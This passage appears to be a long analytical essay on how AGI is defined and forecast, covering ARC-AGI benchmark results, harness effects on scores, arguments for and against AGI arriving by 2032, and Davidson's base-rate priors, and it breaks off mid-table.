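A low score also does not show that AI is far from transforming the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without people. Such a system might need less long-term memory than a human researcher if it could keep its notes in files. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such workarounds are enough. They expect very long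 working memories, which developers already give models to make up for missing long-term storage, to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are based on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Knowing many facts helps little, because each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from only a few examples.

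People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public without special training attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that the average person solves them all.

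AI systems made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years and then improved very quickly. According to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024), scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need to be updated.

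ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder than its predecessor, and the best systems scored about 3% on it in May 2025. ARC Prize reported that the winner of the foundation's public competition later that year reached 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per task. The best score the foundation had verified by July 2026 was 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment, work out how the game responds, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses. The foundation first tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

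The best AI system at launch scored about 0.5%. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions. Under a second set of conditions, which let OpenAI's own software manage the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%.

Human performance on this test is also less uniform than it first appears. The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the published play logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. Both can be true, because the foundation's claim is about whether people can solve a game at all, while OpenAI's estimate averages the efficiency scores of individual testers, including those who got stuck. The baseline for a difficult level comes only from the people who finished it, so a player who matched the baseline on every level would score well above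 the average tester.

### Why one model has two scores

A language model cannot play a game by itself. Other software, called the harness, has to show the model the screen, pass its moves to the game, and control how much of its earlier work it receives before each move.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticised the standard harness on two grounds. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the software summarises a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about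 a sixth of the previous amount.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize then ran its own test of the idea. When Astra came out, ARC Prize ran it in both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter", which preserves reasoning and uses compaction. It also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
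|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning barely affected Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning turned off than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In the standard harness, Astra seems to have spent much of its effort reconstructing what it had already worked out.

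The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them play under the same conditions. It is also the only fair way to measure the rise since March, which was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many reports compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as TNW admitted its own launch coverage had done, but those figures come from different harnesses. The adapter is the better guide to what AI could do in the economy, because OpenAI uses the same memory settings in its products.

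ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. This is reasonable for a system meant to match people at everything, since keeping good notes is a human skill. But human players also keep their train of thought from one move to the next, and the standard harness prevents the model from doing so. The adapter supplied memory but no answers or tools. A third harness let Astra write and run its own programs, and it wrote maze solvers and models of how guards move. ARC Prize treats that result separately because the human testers had no such help.

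At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and the games test only a narrow sample of them. The games have fixed rules, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Many jobs have none of these features. A manager may have to decide what the goal should be, and a scientist may work for years without knowing whether an experiment can succeed. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had said that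 even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Results from office work partly support that caution. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that requires finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, which would matter to an employer.

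### The claim that AGI is already here

Some researchers had declared AGI reached well before Astra. In a comment article in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including the conversational test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. They argued that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual human has either, and that it need not work the way human intelligence does.

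Their point about perfection is a sound reply to anyone who cites a single silly mistake as proof that a model is not intelligent. It is less effective against the psychometric score, because Hendrycks and colleagues ask for abilities that nearly all adults have, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, and not for mastery of every field. A person who permanently lost the ability to form new memories would still be intelligent, yet could not do most jobs without a great deal of help. Whether such a gap disqualifies a machine depends on whether "AGI" describes a kind of mind or a capable worker.

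In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined a strong form of the claim that AGI has been reached, which holds that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He assessed it under several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric definitions because systems lacked some abilities, and under Chollet's definition because they were still poor at learning new skills. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He also included the sceptical position that the term "AGI" is too empty to allow a yes or no.

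Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that nobody else has checked whether they would give the same scores. He also cites the 24% competition result on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that AI learns new skills poorly, but that figure is now far out of date. A supporter of Chollet's definition can still reject the claim that AGI has been reached, but only by pointing to skills that the ARC puzzles do not test.

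He also notices that people who argue for the claim use an easy standard, doing better than people on many tasks, but describe it with a demanding phrase, "a well-educated adult". A chess computer, a search engine and a calculator together also outperform an educated adult on many tasks.

Google DeepMind has tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Its earlier "Levels of AGI" rated depth of performance separately from breadth. It put frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones notes that, by its ratings, no public system had reached "Competent AGI", which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

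In March 2026 DeepMind published a framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, and report where each system falls within the range of human scores. DeepMind also opened a public competition to create tests for the five faculties, including learning and metacognition, where it thought existing tests were weakest.

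This design avoids one weakness of the psychometric score, whose 100% mark may be higher than most adults could achieve. It is clear what it means for a system to beat 80% of adults at learning and 10% at social cognition. However, the design does not specify which percentile, in how many faculties, amounts to AGI. A forecaster could supply that rule, for instance the median adult in all ten faculties, and testers could then determine whether a system meets it.

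### A threshold with money attached

For several years, a large business contract depended on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it, so a declaration could have cost Microsoft a great deal. They reportedly also agreed on the $100 billion profit test mentioned earlier.

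A profit test is easy to check, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that narrow technologies such as the iPhone have earned billions without being generally intelligent. A general system could also fail the test, since it might earn little if competitors offered equally good systems at low prices.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since removed most of the contract terms that depended on AGI. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came earlier. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress. When Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his statement no longer had the commercial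 effect it would have had under the first contract.

While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Aguilera Briones argues that when someone who proposes a standard profits from a particular verdict, the public should ask who can check and revise the standard, though the conflict of interest doesn't make it false. The expert panel was a way to check a declaration, but the companies did not publish the test it would apply.

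### When a test is passed and the verdict does not change

AI systems have now passed several tests that once looked like good measures of general intelligence, but most experts still say that AGI has not arrived. Enthusiasts conclude that sceptics keep raising the standard, while sceptics reply that the earlier standard was too low. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost".

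What people wrote before a result helps to distinguish between these explanations. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not establish AGI, so it cannot fairly be accused of changing its mind about what such a score would prove. Its expectation about efficiency, however, was a prediction about what machines would find hard, and the foundation acknowledged that it was wrong. Someone who predicted that language models would never learn unfamiliar games, and who now says that learning games was never important, has changed their standard.

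The strength of a pass as evidence of AGI depends almost entirely on how often systems that are not AGI would pass. Suppose someone gives a 5% probability that a new model is AGI by their own definition, and is certain that an AGI would pass a given test. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises that probability to about 9.5% if they believe a model short of AGI would pass half the time, and to 51% if they believe it would pass only one time in twenty. People have repeatedly underestimated how often such models would pass. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 without being able to do most human jobs, the sensible conclusion was that puzzles of this kind require less general ability than they seemed to, and that a pass on the next set should count for less.

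Sceptics are therefore often right that passing a test doesn't prove AGI has arrived. But if the test was too easy to prove that, earlier failures on it were also poor evidence that AI was far from being useful or transformative. Someone who cited low ARC scores as a reason for long timelines can't dismiss the high scores as irrelevant and leave the timelines unchanged.

Failures on new tests are also a poor guide to the next ten years because of how the tests are designed. The designers of the ARC tests look for tasks that humans find easy and current AI finds hard, so a score near zero at launch partly reflects their choice of tasks. It shows that a gap exists but is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under standard conditions rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in a little over five months. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI within a decade below 1%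 can point to open-ended work that no system yet does well, but must also explain why this gap will last so much longer than the others did.

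## Arguments from principle that AGI cannot come soon

High test scores do not persuade a sceptic who thinks that current methods lack something general intelligence requires. Yarrow Bouchard took this position in online posts in October and November 2025, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard considered it less likely than Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate in 2024, winning the American presidency in 2028. In the November post, Bouchard wrote that a best guess might be under one in 10,000, and that the only reason to give a higher figure was to stay close to other people's forecasts.

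### The argument from data efficiency

Bouchard defines AGI as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as humans do, and that needs no more experience than a human does to learn a new skill. Bouchard argues that making language models larger will not make them learn this efficiently, and that a new kind of AI could not go from first idea to AGI within seven years.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard deliberately overestimates a professional player's practice at sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. Even then, the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard accepts that AlphaStar might win a best-of-five match, but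 would back the professional in a best-of-100 match spread over a month, because the human would study AlphaStar's habits and AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended.

Bouchard thinks more data and computing power can't make up for this inefficiency, though people who expect AGI soon often hope they will. Citing a calculation by Toby Ord, Bouchard says that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Many skills also leave few records to learn from. Therapists rarely release recordings of their sessions, and business leaders negotiate in private. Even with enough records, a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a person would fall behind whenever circumstances changed. Bouchard therefore doubts that AI could take over AI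 research, where the work changes constantly.

The electricity calculation is a good objection to brute force, but it assumes that developers find no more efficient method. Bouchard accepts that data efficiency has been improving but says it has not improved nearly fast enough, so the argument becomes a claim about the rate of progress rather than an argument from principle. To close a 2,500-fold gap in seven years, efficiency would have to double about every seven and a half months. That would be very fast, but the posts contain no measurement of how quickly efficiency has been rising, which is needed to justify a probability below 0.1%.

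A commenter objected that Bouchard's standard was too high, because AI could automate human work while learning less efficiently than people, and gave driverless taxis as an example. Bouchard replied that these cars operate only in selected areas, with remote staff and engineers who handle special cases. Bouchard argued that if inefficient learners struggle with something as routine as driving, they will do worse at science or management. Another commenter pointed out that AI does not need to be as good as people at many things if it is much faster and cheaper.

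Bouchard conceded in this exchange that an AI able to drive cars, load dishwashers and work on an assembly line, but not to do science, would "certainly be economically transformative" without being AGI. The 0.1% figure therefore applies to AI that learns as humans do, and Bouchard gives no comparably low figure for AI that transforms the economy in other ways.

### How the evidence looks a year later

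Bouchard supported the argument with evidence about the AI systems of 2025, and much of it is now out of date. In October 2025 Bouchard noted that people could solve practically all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the best AI systems scored under 30%. By July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%. Bouchard had written in April 2025 that a high score would show incremental progress toward AGI, while several more years of low scores would show slow progress.

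Bouchard also suggested tests that language models were sure to fail, such as playing a newly released video game. The ARC-AGI-3 games come close to this. When the software preserved its memory, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline, so it was not 2,500 times less efficient than a person at working out an unfamiliar game.

This closes only part of the gap. The games are simple, and Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text. Learning a game's rules for one session is also different from remembering them a month later, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the psychometric test. Bouchard's imagined month-long StarCraft match depends on such lasting learning.

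On programming, Bouchard cited a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, in which programmers took 19% longer when they used an AI assistant. METR tested the tools of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about models released a year and a half later. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, grant that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. They say that unreviewed output leads to high error rates and rising maintenance costs, and cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of the damage. The need for review is a good reason to doubt that AI can replace programmers today, but it does not show that AI slows them down.

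Bouchard's evidence has held up best on the weakness of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Bouchard asked, "What kind of PhD student can't use a computer?" The models of late 2026 can use a computer, but Astra still failed more than half the tasks in OpenAI's test of office workflows.

A sceptic can reply that rising scores exaggerate what AI has learned. Landgrebe and Smith discuss SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real open-source projects on which the best models scored around 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released. It uses code that is not public, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also harder.

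Memorised answers inflate a model's score, but the same audit also found faulty tests that lower it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for success at unfamiliar games, where the player has to discover the rules by experimenting.

### Could a new approach arrive in seven years?

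Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose own median date for AGI is somewhat after 2032, replied to Bouchard in the comments. He agrees that language models will not become AGI, so the exchange was about whether some other approach could succeed in time. Bouchard had written that even if someone discovered the right approach soon, it was extremely unlikely to lead to a working AGI within seven years.

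Byrnes asked readers to imagine being told in 2018 that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars over the next seven years on a method then found in little more than a paper or two, and that researchers would write 40,000 papers about it. Systems that could not pass a school science test in 2018 would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the international mathematics olympiad. This is roughly what happened with language models between 2018 and 2025, though most people would have called the prediction absurd. Byrnes added that a new approach could develop even faster, because researchers now have far more computing power and better software.

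Byrnes then separated two claims that he thought Bouchard was confusing, both about the probability that a new approach goes from obscure papers to AGI in as little as seven years. The strong claim is that this probability is very low, say below 10%. The weak claim is that it is not overwhelmingly high, say below 90%. Byrnes accepted the weak claim but said that Bouchard needed the strong one and had defended only the weak one.

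Bouchard denied having retreated, replying that the speed of recent progress was already familiar, so the example gave no reason to change the estimate. Bouchard added that it might even support the opposite conclusion, since seven years of work on language models had not produced AGI. When Byrnes pressed for a positive reason, Bouchard said that the judgement was an intuition from watching the field, and gave some examples of slower progress. By Bouchard's account, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, dates from 1970, about four decades before it was used to train the breakthrough image-recognition system AlexNet. Yann LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and later said that carrying it out would take at least another decade and probably much longer.

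Byrnes objected to counting from the first paper. He agreed that an idea takes far longer than seven years to go from its first obscure paper to superhuman AI. But the right idea might have appeared ten years ago and still look unimpressive, in which case much of that time has already passed. Backpropagation, Bouchard's own example, was 35 years old in 2005 and unknown to most people outside the field, yet AlexNet was only seven years away.

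The exchange shows what a claim of 0.1% requires. Leaving language models aside, the probability of AGI by 2032 is roughly

probability that the right idea already exists or will appear soon × probability that, if so, it leads to AGI by 2032

For the product to stay under 0.1%, the second probability has to be below 0.5% if the first is 20%, or below 5% if the first is 2%. Bouchard called the first "basically unknowable" and did not give a number for the second. Without an upper limit on either, there is no basis for putting the product below 0.1%.

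Byrnes's example is also limited, because it is a single case, chosen for its fast progress, and both writers think the approach stops short of AGI. It does not justify the even odds he suggested as a starting point. But he needs much less than even odds to rebut Bouchard's 0.1%, and he said he would not have objected if Bouchard had written "<20%".

Bouchard also appealed to the physicist David Deutsch's argument that nobody can know today what scientists will learn later, because predicting the content of a discovery would amount to making it. On this view, anyone who could describe the missing theory of intelligence in detail would already have it. Bouchard concluded that guessing probabilities about new science is nearly pointless.

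Deutsch's argument, if it works, rules out confident forecasts that AGI won't come soon as well as confident forecasts that it will. Byrnes made this point when he said that not knowing how long something will take is no reason to expect it to take more than seven years. The argument is also about the content of discoveries, and we can sometimes predict when discoveries will come without knowing what they will be. Nobody knows which theorems mathematicians will prove next year, but we can safely expect thousands. The timing of one particular breakthrough is much harder to predict, which is a reason to spread the probability over many years, including the next seven.

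### Doubting one's own argument

Even an excellent argument for a tiny probability might contain a mistake. The overall probability has to include what the forecaster would believe if it did:

overall probability = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

Here *c* is the forecaster's confidence in the argument, *p* is the probability of AGI if the argument is sound, and *q* is the probability they would give AGI if it is unsound.

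Suppose someone is 95% sure of an argument that gives a chance of about 0.05% for AGI by 2032, and would say 10% if the argument were wrong. Their overall estimate is then (0.95 × 0.05%) + (0.05 × 10%), or about 0.55%, which is eleven times the argument's own figure. Lowering that figure to zero would only reduce the total to 0.5%, because almost all of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

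The overall probability depends on both the confidence and the fallback figure *q*, as these examples with *p* at 0.05% show.

| Confidence in the argument | Overall, if *q* is 2% | Overall, if *q* is 10% | Overall, if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.15% | 0.55% | 1.55% |
| 99% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| 99.5% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.08% |

A forecaster whose estimate would be 10% if the argument were wrong needs to be about 99.5% sure of the argument to keep the overall estimate at 0.1%. Few people can justify that much confidence in a chain of reasoning about a technology that does not exist yet.

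This calculation may not apply to Bouchard, who gave AGI within seven years significantly less than a 0.1% chance and claimed to be "upwards of 95%" confident in that judgement. Read literally, Bouchard is at least 95% sure that the chance is below 0.1%, which leaves up to a 5% probability that it is higher. With *p* at 0.05% and *c* at 95%, the overall figure still stays below 0.1% as long as *q* is no more than about 1%. Someone who thinks that the true chance might be 0.3% instead of 0.05% can therefore make both claims consistently.

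Bouchard's fallback estimate was probably higher than 1%. The November post mentions that AI experts and elite forecasters gave median dates for AGI after 2045, and those would be natural estimates to adopt if Bouchard's own argument failed. A median twenty years away can leave a substantial probability for the first seven years. If the annual chance were constant and the cumulative probability reached 50% after twenty years, it would be about 22% after seven. The chance might instead be concentrated in the later years, but it would be hard to get the seven-year figure below 1%.

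Bouchard may not have meant the 95% literally. In the discussion with Byrnes, Bouchard compared such numbers to rating a first date seven out of ten, which conveys an impression without claiming precision. "Upwards of 95%" could also mean 99.9%, which would keep the overall figure very low. So Bouchard's forecast may be consistent, but it is incomplete, because someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI needs to know what Bouchard would believe if the argument were wrong.

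The 95% could also mean confidence that no future evidence will push the estimate above 0.1%, but the result is similar. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates a forecaster expects to have later. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of learning something next year that would raise the estimate to 10% should therefore already be at 0.5% or more.

This reasoning does not make every tiny probability suspect. If someone's argument against Jill Stein becoming president contained a mistake, *q* would still be tiny because of the record of American third-party candidates. AGI is different because many informed people who reject Bouchard's argument give AGI a substantial chance. The ARC-AGI-2 evidence that Bouchard offered for a seven-year forecast is also relevant to *c*, because it was overtaken within nine months, which gives Bouchard some reason to trust the rest of the argument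 less.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

A mathematical proof could justify much more confidence that AGI will not come soon than an intuition about the pace of research could. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

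They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. A string of *n* bits describes the situation, so *n* measures how complex it is. In every situation, only some of the possible behaviours count as human-like.

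Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given size, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) is human-like] ≥ (number of human-like behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. For situations of 1,000 bits, a program that succeeds 5.1% of the time could be good enough. Dr. Ingenia does not have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not vanishingly small.

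Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task is still intractable. A problem is intractable if the time to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. If each additional bit doubles the work, for example, a 300-bit problem takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Strictly speaking, they prove only that the task is "NP-hard", but nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

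The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which an earlier theorem had shown to be intractable. The task is to determine which of two cases holds, given examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and one of these is guaranteed to be true.

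Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. If it did better than chance after enough attempts, a perfect program must exist, and if it never did, there is almost certainly no such program. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the earlier theorem, so no such method can exist.

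Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the mistake to where the examples come from. In the informal description, Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof, her method has to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such patterns can't be learned.

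Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with photographs and their labels to show that the proof must be wrong. The same proof would then imply that computers cannot learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A proof with these consequences has not captured what makes human behaviour hard to learn.

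Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People playing chess follow the rules, and people writing sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method can use such structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for instance, looked for the same features in every part of a picture. Children also learn human behaviour within a few years, starting from the biases that evolution gave them. The no free lunch objection has the same weakness.

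Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so that some human behaviour really is unlearnable. He replies that people do such calculations with pen and paper, and that the calculations may be easy to learn if the examples include the intermediate steps. If the examples leave out the secret key, nobody could learn to predict the message, but nothing interesting about intelligence would follow from that. He claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour can be learned.

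The missing definition of "human-like" matters most at this point. Proving that human behaviour is too complex to learn requires a mathematical description of it, detailed enough to distinguish it from things that are easier to learn. The formula above contains a set of acceptable behaviours for each situation but places no condition on them that only humans would meet. A light meter that sorts pictures into bright and dark fits the formula just as well. Adding such a condition would require a precise definition of human-like intelligence.

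Without a definition, it is also unclear whether existing systems already pass. Language models predict the next word a person will write far better than chance, which seems to meet the formula's very low standard. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that current systems fail even this standard, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They could be right under some demanding notion of human-likeness, but the theorem doesn't include one.

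The theorem also does not imply a date. It describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but not the level of complexity at which learning stops being practical. Van Rooij and colleagues direct much of their criticism at people who call AGI inevitable. Nobody has a procedure guaranteed to produce AGI, but a forecaster can give it a 10% chance without one.

### The claim that nobody can model a mind

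Landgrebe and Smith give a different argument that AGI is impossible. A computer runs algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model of something. They believe nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence, because it comes from a complex system, a living person in a changing natural and social environment. Faster computers would not make up for the lack of a model.

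Their argument depends on the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as observing many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from economics, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5% a round. Nearly everyone eventually loses almost everything, while a few players win so much that the average keeps rising.

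Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour is non-ergodic too, so past examples are not a reliable sample of what comes next. Machine learning works reliably only when a system is used in situations like those it trained on. They conclude that in an open-ended world, good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

People have no such guarantee either. They also learn from the past and meet situations unlike any they have experienced, yet they cope well enough to count as intelligent. If the lack of a guarantee made general intelligence impossible, humans would not have it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they do not claim that the mind avoids this problem by non-physical means. They argue that intelligence requires the whole system to function, because even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, harm the brain's performance. But a petrol engine also runs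 badly when one cylinder fails, and an electric motor does the same job without any cylinders. The fact that brains are easily disturbed therefore does not show that intelligence requires a system that works like a brain.

Some of their opponents rely on another idea of Deutsch's, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is an unproven conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a convincing objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a much less convincing one to systems that reach similar results by other means. How much it counts against AGI therefore depends on whether AGI has to reproduce human thought or only match human performance.

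An argument that AGI is impossible also gives a forecaster no information about when AGI will arrive if the argument is wrong. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that Landgrebe and Smith are right, and who would otherwise give AGI a 10% chance by 2032, should lower that figure to 7%. To reach 0.1%, the forecaster would have to be 99% sure that AGI is impossible.

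## Base rates and starting probabilities

An argument that AGI is far away lowers a probability that the forecaster already held, so the result depends on the starting probability. Many people start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in a set of past cases, called a reference class. AGI's own record doesn't provide a useful base rate. Dividing successes by attempts would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1902, and after 70 years of failure it would give AGI a probability of zero next year and in every year after that.

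In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AGI might arrive without looking at how AI works. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort is going into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

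### Laplace's rule

Davidson began with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's problem of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace treated every day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and initially assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. These assumptions give a probability of (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, explains this formula as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

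For AGI, each year of research is a trial. After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 0.80

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure as too high. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Sixty-four failures reduce the effect of this optimistic starting point but do not remove it. The result also depends on how long each trial lasts. The ten-year probability falls from 91% to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

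### The first-trial probability

Davidson's solution was to replace the initial 50% with an estimate of how likely AGI really was in the first year of research. He called this the first-trial probability. If it is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failed years, is

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Davidson's number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 a year and sees 50 years of failure. With *v* = 1, the estimate falls to 1/150. With *v* = 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thought far too big a change, since 50 failures in a row would not be surprising at 1/100 a year. With *v* = 10, it barely moves, to 1/105. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

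At *v* = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* implies an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. Someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

To choose a value, Davidson looked at four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
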